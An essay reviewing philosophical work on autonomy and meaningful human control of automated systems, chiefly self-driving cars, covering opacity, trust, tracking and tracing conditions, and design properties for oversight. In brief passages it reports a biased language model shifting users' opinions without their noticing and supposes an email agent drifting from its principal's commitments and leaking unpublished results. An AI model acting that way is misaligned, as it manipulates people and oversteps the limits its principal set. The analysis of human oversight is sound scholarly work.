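### Noticing a failure and knowing what to change

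Using a tool well includes knowing when to stop relying on it. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, point out that many technologies help users recognize when to do so. A broken shovel looks and feels wrong. Radiologists pause an MRI scan when they can see that the patient is not holding their breath. Pilots memorize what to do when an indicator lights up. Most AI systems give no comparable signals, and they can report high confidence in an answer that is badly wrong. Users then carry on, feeling competent, while their decisions no longer serve their aims. In this sense, the silent failure at Culver City was a loss of agency as well as a danger.

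Buijsman and colleagues do not expect much from current methods of explaining AI outputs, because these have not helped users tell right answers from wrong ones. They would rather have a system warn its user when a situation is unlike anything in its training data, though they admit that evidence for this is still lacking. Another remedy is to give people work of their own instead of having them correct a machine. In a breast cancer screening study that they cite, one radiologist and one AI system examined the images independently, and either could send a patient for further tests. Together they found more cancers than the usual pair of radiologists, and the radiologist kept practising the whole skill.

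Losing a skill is often harmless. A programmer who can no longer write routine code unaided may be better off if she produces better software with an AI assistant. The loss matters when she has to judge the assistant's work or manage without it. Buijsman and colleagues cite a study in which AI prompts helped students write specific comments on one another's work. Once the prompts were gone, the comments became shorter and more generic. The study did not look at long-term effects, so it is better evidence of reliance on the prompts than of a lost ability.

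Someone who dislikes an outcome also needs to know what would change it. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) defines a system as opaque to a person to the extent that the person is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. Vaassen adopts a view of causation on which X explains Y if changing X, while leaving the other causes alone, goes along with a change in Y or its probability. This requires fairly little understanding, since people can know what turning a volume knob does to the sound without knowing any electronics.

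Vaassen imagines a program called GOV-1 that handles all applications for government jobs and selects candidates more reliably than anything else. Applicants who do not know what it looks for cannot prepare, for instance by getting a different degree or finding better references. A second system that checked its decisions might catch mistakes, but it would not help applicants plan. The blind commuter has a similar problem if his car will not run in some kinds of weather. He needs to know which kinds before he accepts a job across town, but he does not need to know how the car detects rain.

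### Wanting what the technology supplies

People worried about how technology changes human ends long before there were automated cars. Alfred Nordmann contrasts current debates about autonomous vehicles, which concern who is responsible, with Langdon Winner's wider question of how technology limits human freedom. The key term in Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) is *reverse adaptation*, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means." For example, the wish to get about becomes a wish to own a car, and then a need for motorways. Winner also gives an example from American schools, where computer-scored tests could not measure writing, and people worried that pupils' writing was getting worse because teachers had less reason to require it.

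Winner also distinguished the *use* of a technology from its *utilization*, in which people enjoy the product but have no part in setting the system's goals or choosing its design. A passenger in a driverless taxi is a good example of utilization. The crisis Winner described was that the relationship between car and driver had become problematic. He did not think that machines had taken over or that "the car literally drives itself", which was then only a metaphor.

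Reverse adaptation can happen without opacity. People may know that they want a car because their town has no buses, but knowing this does not give them another way to travel. Opacity adds the danger that people's ends may change without their noticing. Buijsman and colleagues hold that a change in someone's values can be authentic only if the person could in principle become aware of it. They cite an experiment in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model biased towards one answer. The writers tended to adopt the model's view, both in their posts and when asked for their own opinion afterwards. Only 10 percent noticed the bias when the model agreed with what they already thought, and 30 percent when it did not.

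This is good evidence that a system can shift a person's opinion in the short term without the person noticing. Buijsman and colleagues suggest that repeated shifts could add up to different values over the years, which is plausible but still a conjecture. An opinion about social media is also quite different from the goals people pursue by travelling.

Borgmann (1984), in *The Difference Between Things and Devices*, is more concerned with what people stop doing. He compares a wood stove with central heating. The stove was the centre of the house and gave the family tasks: the father cut the wood, the children kept the firebox full and the mother built the fire. Central heating supplies only the warmth, instantly and in every room, and its machinery is hidden. Borgmann calls such a thing a *device*. Engineers can replace all of a device's machinery and its function will still be familiar,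 as it was when quartz watches replaced spring-driven ones.

Borgmann argues that users who learned how their devices work would understand the machinery only intellectually, because nobody acquires a bodily skill by looking after a microchip. If he is right, explaining an automated car's decisions to its passengers would not restore what they have lost by no longer driving.

How much users have lost depends on who they are. An essay in Christianity Today (2004) objects that some advanced devices, such as a Viking kitchen range, engage people, but agrees that cars have become more like Borgmann's devices over time. If so, automation would take away a kind of engagement that was already declining. Borgmann accepts that people often found the work around a stove burdensome, and in *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life*, the book that contains the chapter, he also credits technology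 with conquering hunger and disease. The blind commuter has no driving to give up, and a car may well take him to the shared meals and celebrations that Borgmann values.

### When trust can stand in for understanding

These worries may seem to apply too widely, since people take medicines, board aircraft and follow their doctors' advice without understanding them, and this does not usually look like a loss of autonomy. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argues that such reliance is often rational. A person without evidence for a claim can still have good reason to believe it if she has good reason to think that someone else has the evidence. Anyone who tried to work everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Even experts depend on one another. Hardwig describes a physics article with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived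 at a given number in it. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski goes further and argues that believing on authority follows from governing oneself conscientiously.

This is a convincing reply to the claim that opacity by itself destroys agency. But Hardwig requires that a chain of people relying on one another end with someone who has the evidence, and for a learning system it matters what that evidence covers. As with Matthias's elevators, an engineer may know from tests how often a self-driving car stops for trucks without knowing whether it will stop for the next one. Passengers can rely on her for the general claim, just as patients can rely on a trial showing that a drug works before anyone knows how.

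Trust is therefore more suitable for a passenger than for someone who has to supervise the system. Hardwig's layperson may raise objections, but has to let the experts decide whether those objections are sound. The driver of a partly automated car, however, has to overrule the system whenever it is wrong, and she can't tell when it is wrong just from believing that it is generally reliable. Trust may even delay her response, since Buijsman and colleagues cite research in which people who trusted a self-driving car more took longer to react.

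A passenger who doesn't understand how the car works needs a track record for it. The record should cover conditions like those in which she will travel and the software the car is running now, because an update can make earlier results obsolete. She also needs someone who understands that record and has no motive to distort it. Hardwig allows laypeople to refuse to defer to experts who have an interest in the outcome, are lying, or are covering for their peers. He adds that such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the arguments themselves. A carmaker's own safety figures deserve this kind of suspicion until outsiders can check them.

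Hardwig writes about belief, but people who act on trust also need *recourse*, something they can do if the trust proves misplaced, such as stopping the car, getting a second opinion, or complaining to someone who can change the system. A formal right to disagree may not be enough. Buijsman and colleagues discuss NarxCare, a program that predicts whether patients who ask for opioids might be addicted. Its predictions draw on everything the patients have bought, which can include painkillers for a pet. A doctor who knows about the pet has a good reason to disregard the warning, but doctors who prescribe more than the program advises risk losing their licences.

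Trust has limits. Even if GOV-1 had an excellent record, honest experts to vouch for it and an appeals procedure, applicants would still not know how to prepare. Hardwig also confines his argument to claims that can have evidence. A cardiologist may know what an operation is likely to achieve without knowing whether the patient should want to take the risk. An engineer can likewise work out which route is fastest, but a passenger needs no expertise to prefer the one along the river.

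## The theory of meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their theory of control on the idea that people can control a system without operating it directly. For example, a passenger who wants her car to take the river road does not need to hold the steering wheel. They argue that a system is under meaningful human control only if its behaviour responds to human reasons and somebody involved understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. The phrase "meaningful human control" is a few years older than the theory. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36 and note that it still has no universally accepted definition.

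### Why being in the loop is not enough

People who worry about automation often ask for a human "in the loop" who must approve what the machine does or can stop it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think this is not enough. They borrow an example from Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, in which an operator's whole job is to push a button when a light goes on. The system cannot act without her, but she decides very little. She does not know why the light is on, and she cannot influence what turns it on, which may matter more than who pushes the button.

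More information would not help an operator who cannot use it. A person can make a real difference through deliberate action and still be unable to respond properly under the circumstances, or misunderstand what the system can do. The driver in Culver City was in the loop for the whole trip because he could have braked at any time.

Control also matters for legal responsibility. Some kinds of liability require only that a person caused the harm, but criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A government can formally designate someone as responsible for an autonomous weapon, but if that person lacks the necessary control, blaming them is unfair, and a court may refuse to convict.

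Being in the loop may not be necessary either. Peter Asaro holds that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda disagrees, because commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures will use an autonomous weapon only where it behaves as they intend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a controller can be far away in space and time, but they think he relies too much on existing procedures. They cite the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, who says that before using such a weapon, a general would need to know whether it can comply with the law on that particular battlefield, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether her staff could switch it off immediately. A procedure can require her to consider these questions even if she isn't able to.

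### Guidance control

Philosophers have long asked what kind of control makes people responsible for ordinary actions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from *compatibilism*, the view that people can be responsible for what they do even if their actions have causes like any other event. Because compatibilists do not base responsibility on a special human power to escape causation, they have no general reason to think that responsibility disappears whenever a machine takes over a decision.

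Fischer and Ravizza's compatibilist theory of guidance control has two conditions. The process that leads to an action, which they call its mechanism, must be *moderately reasons-responsive* and must be the agent's own.

Suppose that someone in the street needs help and two neighbours stay indoors. One is agoraphobic. He knows that he ought to go out and that he could help without serious risk, but his phobia makes it extremely difficult. The other is lazy, and would have gone out for a better reason, for instance if the person outside had been her sister. Her mechanism responds to reasons, although it did not respond to this one, so she is responsible for staying in and he probably is not. A moderately reasons-responsive mechanism must recognise strong reasons and act on them in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, but need not do so every time. Imagining the sister in the street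 is only a way to learn how the lazy neighbour actually makes decisions, so it does not matter that she had no power to put her sister there.

The ownership condition deals with cases such as brainwashing. A brainwashed person may weigh reasons and adapt to circumstances well, but someone else implanted the mechanism by which she does so. Fischer and Ravizza say that people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. To do this, they must believe, on suitable evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for those effects. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has taken responsibility for deciding that way and cannot blame the outcome on the coin.

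Fischer and Ravizza wrote mainly about mechanisms inside one person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory by treating an automated system as part of the mechanism through which people act. The lazy neighbour both responds to reasons and owns the mechanism that does so, but in an automated car, software does much of the responding, while the people who could take responsibility for it sit behind the wheel or work for the manufacturer. The theory therefore needs one condition for how the system behaves, called tracking, and another for the people who use or make it, called tracing.

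### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to explain what it means for a machine to respond to reasons. Suppose you are watching Federer play Nadal in the Wimbledon final, and you go to the kitchen for coffee when Federer is about to win. While you are away, it starts to rain, and the BBC switches to a recording of last year's final, which Federer also won. You come back, see him serve for the match, and turn off the television. Later the match resumes and he wins. Your belief that he is the champion is true and well grounded, but you did not know it, because you would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

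Nozick therefore adds two conditions to the requirements that a statement P is true and that the person believes it:

- If P were false, the person would not believe P.
- If P were true, the person would believe P.

Both are *subjunctive conditionals*, statements about what would happen in circumstances that may differ from the actual ones. They have to hold across a range of similar situations, so a single correct answer does not establish them. The same test applies to a sensor that tells a military commander whether there are children near a target. It should report children if they are there and not if they aren't.

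An image classifier that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe fails this test. It had been trained to tell wolves from huskies in photographs, and it sorted new pictures correctly. But most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and the huskies did not, and the classifier relied only on the snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. It sorted the new pictures correctly only because none of them showed a husky in snow or a wolf without it.

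The car in Culver City had a similar weakness. It relied on the vehicle in front. This usually works because the lane is normally clear up to that vehicle, but it fails when the vehicle has just changed lanes to avoid a fire truck. Hours of smooth driving in traffic could not have revealed the problem, just as more pictures of wolves in snow would not have revealed the classifier's flaw.

A system has to respond both to facts, which *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) calls *world-tracking*, and to people's reasons, which it calls *reason-tracking*. A car that detects a cyclist perfectly but passes a few inches from her elbow does not respond to the reason for leaving her room. A car that would leave plenty of room but misclassifies her as a shadow fails at world-tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that a system "demonstrably and verifiably" respond to the human moral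 reasons relevant in the circumstances. A good record that results from luck does not meet this requirement, because someone must be able to check that the system responds to those reasons.

"System" here includes the machine, the people who operate it, the roads and the traffic rules. Engineers can therefore improve tracking without changing the software. For example, if a car cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists, a city can give it a separate lane away from them.

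### Tracing

When a drunk driver is to blame for a crash because of her earlier choice to drink, philosophers say her responsibility *traces back* to that choice. Tracing can also clear a driver of blame. If someone had secretly drugged her tea or tampered with her brakes, the responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

In the usual examples, the earlier choice and the later act belong to one person. Automated systems involve several people, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven show with the case of a pilot. Modern aircraft have collision avoidance systems that steer them away from one another, and in a split-second emergency the pilot defers to the system by default. He can override it, and sometimes should, for instance when the other pilot is obviously ignoring her own system. If he needs to override it and finds that he cannot, he can do nothing at that moment. But van den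 Hoven had argued in earlier work that a pilot has a duty to check, or have someone check for him, before he starts, whether his equipment will let him do what he ought to do. If he skipped that check, the accident traces back to him.

No pilot can inspect everything, so he relies on mechanics, inspectors and engineers. If he made every check he reasonably could, and the fault lay in somebody else's work, responsibility may trace back to that person instead. Designers also have a duty to build the system so that its users can make these checks without undue difficulty. In Culver City, the driver could have read his manual, but only the designers could have given him a way to check from his seat whether the car had detected the truck.

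The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to meet two requirements. She must understand, or be in a position to understand, both what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits well but assume that its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility for its use but overestimate what it can do. The condition fails because the necessary knowledge is divided between them. The same may happen with cars if engineers know the limits and leave the responsibility to drivers, who accept it on a screen of terms and conditions without knowing what they are accepting.

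Read literally, the "at least one person" requirement is weak. A junior engineer who understands a car's limits and feels responsible for them would meet it even if she had no authority to change anything, although nobody would say that she controls the car. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven clearly want more, because they say that tracing should ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm, not merely that there is someone to blame afterwards. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, also reads the condition this way, requiring that the responsible person have suitable training and that the system make it technically feasible for her to act. This brings psychology into the theory, since a driver supervising a car satisfies the condition only if people can really do that job.

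### Proximal and distal reasons

Any action has many reasons behind it, so Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio arranged these reasons on a scale. Veluwenkamp (2022) illustrates the scale with their example of a car steering right. The driver may intend to leave the highway in order to go home, so that she can go to bed early and do well at work the next day. Her intention to leave the highway is a *proximal* reason, which is simple and close in time to the car's movement. Her wish to do well at work is a *distal* reason, which is more complex and further away in time. Laws and social norms are usually even more distal.

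A system may respond well to proximal reasons and badly to distal ones. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, observe that a car can slow down, merge and yield to pedestrians whenever it should and still fail to follow the driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. They find the same problem in software agents, and their main example is an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. Each reply might look fine by itself while the agent's replies gradually stop reflecting her commitments, such as keeping unpublished work confidential.

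Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also suggest that a car should follow the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. In their example, a driver called Lucy wants to drive home herself, and the car lets her. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, the car takes over and avoids a collision, because her wish to steer now conflicts with her wish to get home safely.

They offer this rule only as an example, and it would not work well for every car, because a reason's distance does not measure its importance. If a child runs into the road, the reason to brake is about as proximal as a reason can be, and it conflicts with the more distal plan to be home by six. The rule still gives the right answer, but only because protecting other people is more distal than being punctual. Someone has to make sure that every urgent reason has a norm like this behind it, and then the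 choice of norms, more than the rule, mostly determines what the car does.

### A car with two modes

Either the driver or the automation can drive a *dual-mode* car. Suppose a driver who is late for work switches on a Level 2 feature, which she must supervise, and sets it to ten miles an hour above the speed limit. She wants to arrive quickly and unhurt. The traffic code requires her to keep to the limit and watch the road. The manufacturer wants customers to enjoy the feature, so the car seldom reminds them to pay attention.

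| Whose reason | What it asks of the car | Does the car track it? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver (proximal) | Brake when I press the pedal | Yes |
| Driver (more distal) | Get me there quickly | Yes, it holds the speed she set |
| Driver (more distal) | Get me there unhurt | Only if the car or the driver notices the danger |
| Traffic code | Keep to the limit | No, it accepts a higher speed |
| Traffic code | Have somebody watching the road | Poorly, if it only senses pressure on the wheel |
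| Manufacturer | Do not annoy the customer | Yes |

The driver is in control by an everyday standard, since the car does whatever she tells it to do. But it responds badly to her most important wish, which is to stay safe. Once she stops watching, her safety depends on the car detecting every danger, which it was not designed to do. The car also does little to check whether she is watching.

The theory gives some entries in the table more weight than others. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that an automated car should always obey all traffic rules and sometimes follow unwritten conventions that protect other road users, but should perhaps ignore an individual driver's idiosyncratic reading of the rules. The speed limit therefore takes priority over her hurry. The manufacturer's commercial wish to please customers can hardly outweigh the safety of people on the road. But if the engineers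 had found that drivers ignore frequent alerts, there would be a safety reason to keep alerts rare.

This car probably fails the tracing condition too. The driver knows the law holds her responsible, but she may have a poor idea of what the car will miss and how long she can stay attentive. The engineers may know both but believe that the terms of use have transferred the responsibility to her. To satisfy the condition, the manufacturer could train drivers until they understand the car, or assign the responsibility to people in the company who already do.

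The car would track the driver's reasons better if it detected that she had stopped watching, reminded her, and then slowed down and stopped at the roadside when she did not react. She would do less of the driving, and might be annoyed, but the car would do more of what she wants overall. In this sense, less direct operation can mean more meaningful control. Train passengers already accept something similar when they decide where to go and leave the speed and braking to others. Baum and colleagues recommend a comparable approach for the research leader. Approving every message would defeat the purpose of having an agent, so she should specify rules, values and when it should consult her before it starts, and revise them after looking at what it did.

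This works only if the automation responds better than the person it replaces. If the car mistakes a plastic bag for a wreck and takes over the steering from Lucy, she has less control of every kind.

More control by humans can also mean less control by the user. In another of Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's stories, a driver called John comes upon a crash but wants to drive on because he is tired. His car disables the steering wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to go and help, as the law requires. John has lost control of his car, but the theory can count it as under meaningful human control because it responds to the legislators' reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not insist that cars should behave like this. But the story shows that a car could satisfy the theory and still leave its passenger with very little of the self-determination that Santoni de Sio and Fossa want designers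 to protect.

### What the theory leaves open

The tracking condition requires the reasons to be human and relevant, but it does not specify whose they should be. They may come from drivers, designers, legislators or others, depending on the use. An automated car need not be able to follow the laws of war, and a care robot should respond more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. People who accept the theory can therefore disagree about whether a particular car is under meaningful human control, because they disagree about what the car should do.

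The theory also does not set how reliable a system must be. Nozick's conditionals sound strict, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not want to exclude systems that work with probabilities, so they propose a "reasonable threshold" that depends on the purpose. If a car brakes for 999 of every 1,000 stopped trucks, the theory does not determine whether that is enough. The average also does not show which trucks the car misses. If it misses them at random, it tracks trucks imperfectly, but if it misses every truck of a certain shape, it does not track trucks of that shape at all.

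A system under meaningful human control can still do terrible things. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. The weapon does what she wants, and she understands both the weapon and her responsibility, so it is under meaningful human control and she is guilty. They are right to leave goodness out of the definition, because people need to be able to say that somebody was in control of an atrocity. But certifying that a system is under meaningful human control does not show that it is safe or fair.

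### Good reasons and actual reasons

Veluwenkamp finds an ambiguity in the word "reasons". A *motivating reason* is what moves somebody to act, usually a belief together with a desire. A *normative reason* is a fact that counts in favour of acting. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. This distinction differs from the one between proximal and distal reasons, since a person can be wrong about her career as well as about the next turn.

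Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe the reasons on their scale as intentions and plans, which are states of mind. Veluwenkamp argues that a system should track normative reasons instead. An addict who takes a drug acts on a motivating reason, her overwhelming desire, but theories like Fischer and Ravizza's say that she lacks control because she cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping. A theory of machines that takes its plausibility from theirs should therefore be about good reasons too. The example of the stopped truck supports his view. A driver who wrongly believes that the lane is clear wants the car to keep going, but the truck is a reason to brake whatever she believes.

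This causes a difficulty for supporters of the theory who use tracking to work out who is responsible. They hold that a car is under the control of the people whose reasons it follows. That makes sense for motivating reasons, because every intention belongs to somebody. But many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that normative reasons are *agent-neutral*, meaning that a reason for one person is a reason for everyone. If braking would save a life, the driver, the engineer and the legislator all have the same reason to want the car to brake, so its braking does not single out any of them. Similarly, a weapon designed to minimise casualties might track a good reason, but we could not tell from this who should answer for an unjust death.

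Veluwenkamp sees three possible solutions. Supporters of the theory could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, but this would make an engineering standard depend on one side of an old dispute in ethics. They could return to motivating reasons and find another justification for the theory. Or they could assign responsibility by tracing instead of tracking, which he prefers. This seems the best of the three, since the tracing condition already depends on who understands the system and their responsibility for it.

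If tracking concerns normative reasons, a problem arises that Veluwenkamp does not discuss. The unlawful commander's weapon responds to what she wants but not to the facts that count against the attack, so it fails the tracking condition and is not under meaningful human control. Tracing can still show that she is guilty. But supporters of the theory can no longer say, at least in a case this extreme, that a system under meaningful human control may serve bad ends. They have to decide whether "control" means that the system does what somebody wants or what there is good reason to do.

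Kozlovski raises the opposite objection. A gambling addict tells his car to take him to a casino, where he will lose the money for his child's education. He has strong normative reasons not to go, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse. Veluwenkamp could reply that a passenger's choice of destination is itself a normative reason to go there, because people are entitled to run their own lives. The harm to the child makes this reply harder to accept, but leaving that problem to the family or the courts is more plausible than leaving it to the car. Designers can also decide in advance that the car will not consider the passenger's motives.

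### When reasons do not settle the matter

Even when a system tracks all the right reasons, those reasons may not determine a single answer. Kozlovski calls this *reasons underdetermination*. His standard example, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is a person choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither career has to be better than the other, but they are not equally good either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers should settle the choice, and for most people it would not. Tossing a coin also seems the wrong way to choose a career, although it is a reasonable way to choose between identical tins of soup.

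Kozlovski thinks such cases are common, and that they cause trouble for tracking because a system has to weigh reasons before it can act on them. He particularly criticizes the scale of proximal and distal reasons, which he takes to assign each reason a numerical value. He imagines an officer who has to decide how to deal with mutinous soldiers and asks a computer to calculate the best balance between justice, deterrence and reconciliation. The computer could produce a number, but there is no unit for measuring the three against one another.

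This criticism of the scale is only partly fair. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's rule requires ranking reasons by how distal they are, which can be done without measuring them. But the ranking doesn't help when two reasons are about equally distal. For example, a shortcut through a village might save the passenger ten minutes but expose the residents to more noise. Both her time and their quiet matter, and neither is obviously closer to turning left.

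How serious the problem is depends on what tracking requires. If a system must always find the single best action, underdetermination makes tracking impossible in many situations. But Nozick's conditionals do not seem to require that much. A car could count as tracking the relevant reasons if it takes either acceptable route but would avoid the village given a decisive reason, such as a school letting out. Somebody still has to decide what the car does when the reasons don't settle the route, and if a company decides to send every car through the village, the residents may want to question that decision.

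Kozlovski mentions several ways of deciding. One is to make a vague standard precise, for example by setting a maximum number of cars an hour. Another, from the philosopher Ruth Chang, is to commit to one of the options, which gives a person a new reason to choose it and partly shapes who she is. A car cannot commit for its passenger, but it could ask her beforehand. A system might also make no recommendation. That may suit a program that advises doctors, but a moving car cannot abstain, because carrying on is also a choice.

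Tracing also becomes harder, because the responsible person may have to explain a decision that the reasons did not settle. Suppose a program recommends giving an organ to patient A, and the doctor follows it. If patient B asks why, the doctor cannot just cite A's age, because other facts favoured B. Kozlovski says that the doctor would need to know what trade-offs the designers built into the program. Doctors who decide without a computer face the same question, and an honest doctor might answer that both patients had a strong claim and that the hospital uses a certain rule in such cases. A doctor who follows a program can give this answer only if she knows that there was such a choice and who made it, and she cannot learn either from a program that presents its recommendation as simply the best.

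### Whether anyone understands a learned system

The tracing condition requires somebody to understand what the system can do. Matthias argued that nobody can predict a learning machine well enough to control it, and if he is right, such machines might never satisfy the condition. Whether they can depends largely on what "understand" means. As Kozlovski points out, it could mean knowing how the system typically behaves or having expert knowledge of its internal workings, and the theory is deliberately vague about this so that it can fit different uses.

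Kozlovski discusses a case in which knowing a program's typical behaviour is not enough. Herbert, a personnel manager, rejects an applicant called April because an accredited program recommends rejecting her. The program is biased against Black women, but it gives no reasons for its recommendations, and Herbert justifiably believes it is unbiased. Kozlovski concludes that Herbert is not directly to blame for the discrimination and cannot explain it to April. But the tracing condition requires only one suitable person, who need not be Herbert. Whoever accredited the program could have found the bias by comparing its recommendations for different groups of applicants, without knowing anything about how it works internally. This supports Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's view that closing a responsibility gap does not always require explainable software.

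But testing has limits, as the wolf and husky classifier shows. Someone who tested it only on pictures like those it had learned from would have thought she understood it. To find the mistake, she would have had to think of testing it on a picture of a husky in the snow. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, discusses similar errors in science, such as a program that classifies scans as cancerous based on non-medical information in the image. Scientists struggle to anticipate these errors because the programs often rely on features that do not correspond to any human concept.

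Ratti adapts tracking and tracing to scientific research and argues against the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who thought that machine learning pushes humans out of the centre of science. Ratti holds that scientists keep control over important parts of the work even when they cannot interpret what a network has learned. They can also make choices that let them understand more. In psychiatry, for instance, a program can use measurements chosen by experts, such as cortical thickness, or it can construct its own features from raw images, but those features are much harder to interpret. Ratti therefore treats control as a matter of degree that increases as a system meets the tracking and tracing conditions more fully.

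This is a sensible amendment for cars. An engineer may understand very well how a car behaves on dry motorways by day, where her company has tested it thoroughly, but barely understand how it behaves on snowy village streets. The tracing condition would then be satisfied for the motorway but not for the village, and the company could limit the car to roads where somebody understands its behaviour. If the engineer knows that she cannot predict what the car will do in the snow, that knowledge may make her responsible for letting it drive there, but it does not give her control and so does not satisfy the tracing condition. The tracking condition also rules out a claim of control there, since nobody could verify that the car responds to reasons in conditions that nobody has tested.

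Baum and colleagues instead hold that a person who sends out an agent is *strictly answerable* for what it does. She owes an explanation to the people it affects, even if she was not at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. If the research leader's agent sends unpublished results to a journalist, she has to answer to her collaborators, however carefully she wrote its instructions. The collaborators then have someone to turn to, although this does not show that anyone understood the agent. Holding a person answerable in this way is also fair only to the extent that she had a real opportunity to take precautions. The research leader could take her time over the instructions and read the logs afterwards. A driver's main precaution is to keep watching the road, and whether that gives her a real chance to prevent a crash depends on how well people can keep their attention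 on it.

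## Turning the theory into design requirements

To make a system responsive to human reasons, engineers need to know which parts and procedures would produce that responsiveness, and which observations would show that it is absent. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) proposed four properties for this purpose in *Meaningful human control*. The team of engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers at Delft University of Technology found the properties by discussing what would satisfy the tracking and tracing conditions, not by testing real systems. They consider the properties necessary but not sufficient for meaningful human control.

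### Four properties

Carmakers already specify an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which their automation is meant to work, such as certain types of road and weather. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add moral conditions to the technical ones and call the result a *moral operational design domain*. A car's designers should distinguish what it can do from what it ought to do, just as people can injure somebody with a hammer but ought to use it on nails. The designers would first list everything the car may meet on the road, then interview the people it affects. Those people's reasons may conflict, since one may want a shorter journey and another may want quieter streets.

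Engineers can enforce some of these limits directly. Geofencing keeps a vehicle out of an area, and envelope protection blocks pilot commands that would take an aircraft beyond its limits. Moral limits are harder to enforce because people disagree about them and often cannot measure what matters, so Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues leave it to humans to decide when a system may depart from its domain. The property is missing if the company has no document stating where the car ought not to drive and why, or if the document rules out the street in front of a school at closing time but a tester can still switch the automation on there.

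The second property is that humans and machines have *compatible representations* of the task, of each other's limits and of who is doing what. A driver is in serious danger if they think the car is in control when its software has assigned control to them. Designers also have to choose how much the car should represent. It may need only a pedestrian's position and path, or also an estimate of the person's age and intentions. To make the representations compatible, engineers could train drivers, build displays that show what the car has detected and what it will do next, and check the planner's assumptions about human behaviour against real people. The car could also begin a manoeuvre gently and look for signs that the driver has noticed before committing to it.

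Some researchers would rather have the machine infer people's goals from their behaviour, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because people depart systematically from the rational planning the method assumes. A simple test for compatible representations is to pause a simulated drive at random moments, ask the driver who is steering and what the car has detected, and compare the answers with the log. If the answers often differ from the log, the driver and the car lack compatible representations.

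Humans must also have the *ability and authority* to act on their responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take a rule from the engineer Frank Flemisch and his co-authors, which can be written as:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

People should have authority only over tasks they are able to perform, and responsibility only for tasks over which they have authority. Ability includes tools and time as well as skill. A manager who may overrule a hiring program but signs every recommendation without looking at the candidates has authority she can no longer really use. In a car, engineers would provide working controls, early warnings and a safe fallback for when the driver does not respond. If most test drivers need four seconds to react and the car warns them two seconds before a collision, most of them lack the ability to respond in time.

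Finally, there should be *explicit links* between what the system does and people who are aware of their moral responsibility. Everyone who makes a morally significant decision about the system should know at the time that they are responsible for it, and an investigator who starts from an outcome should be able to find the decisions behind it easily. A company would therefore record who approved each design choice, what effects they expected, and which software version contains it. To test this, an auditor could pick one odd manoeuvre from the fleet's records and ask who made the decisions that led to it.

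Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that this demands more than the original tracing condition. The stricter version is better because, combined with the rule about authority, it stops a company from relying on a junior engineer who has no power to change the car.

### Auditing a supervised car

One example from Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues is an imaginary car that can complete a whole trip without help under normal circumstances. The manufacturer advertises this, but the driver has to supervise constantly. She may take her hands off the wheel, and the car does not monitor whether she is alert. When it needs her, it shows a message and sounds a loud alarm. It uses machine learning, trained on data from public roads, to recognise objects and predict other people's behaviour.

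An auditor who had only this description could report the following:

| Property | What the auditor finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moral operational design domain | No limits on where, when or for what purpose the car may drive itself | Missing |
| Compatible representations | Advertising stresses autonomy while the driver must supervise; the car has no information about her attention | Missing on both sides |
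| Ability and authority | She can brake and steer at any time, but an alarm sounds only if the car detects that it needs her | Authority present, ability doubtful |
| Links to responsible people | No record of who chose the training data or left out driver monitoring | Not shown |

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call a car that needs constant supervision "conditionally automated", but that is SAE's term for Level 3, and such a car is at Level 2. A buyer who looked up the term would misunderstand what the driver has to do.

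The finding on ability matters most for safety. The alarm doesn't help in a silent failure, when the driver's ability depends entirely on her attention, and nothing in the car helps her stay attentive. The manufacturer could add a camera that tracks her eyes and have the car slow down and stop if she keeps looking away. It could also satisfy the inequality by accepting responsibility for undetected obstacles. That would be fairer to the driver, but it alone would not make the people in front of the car any safer.

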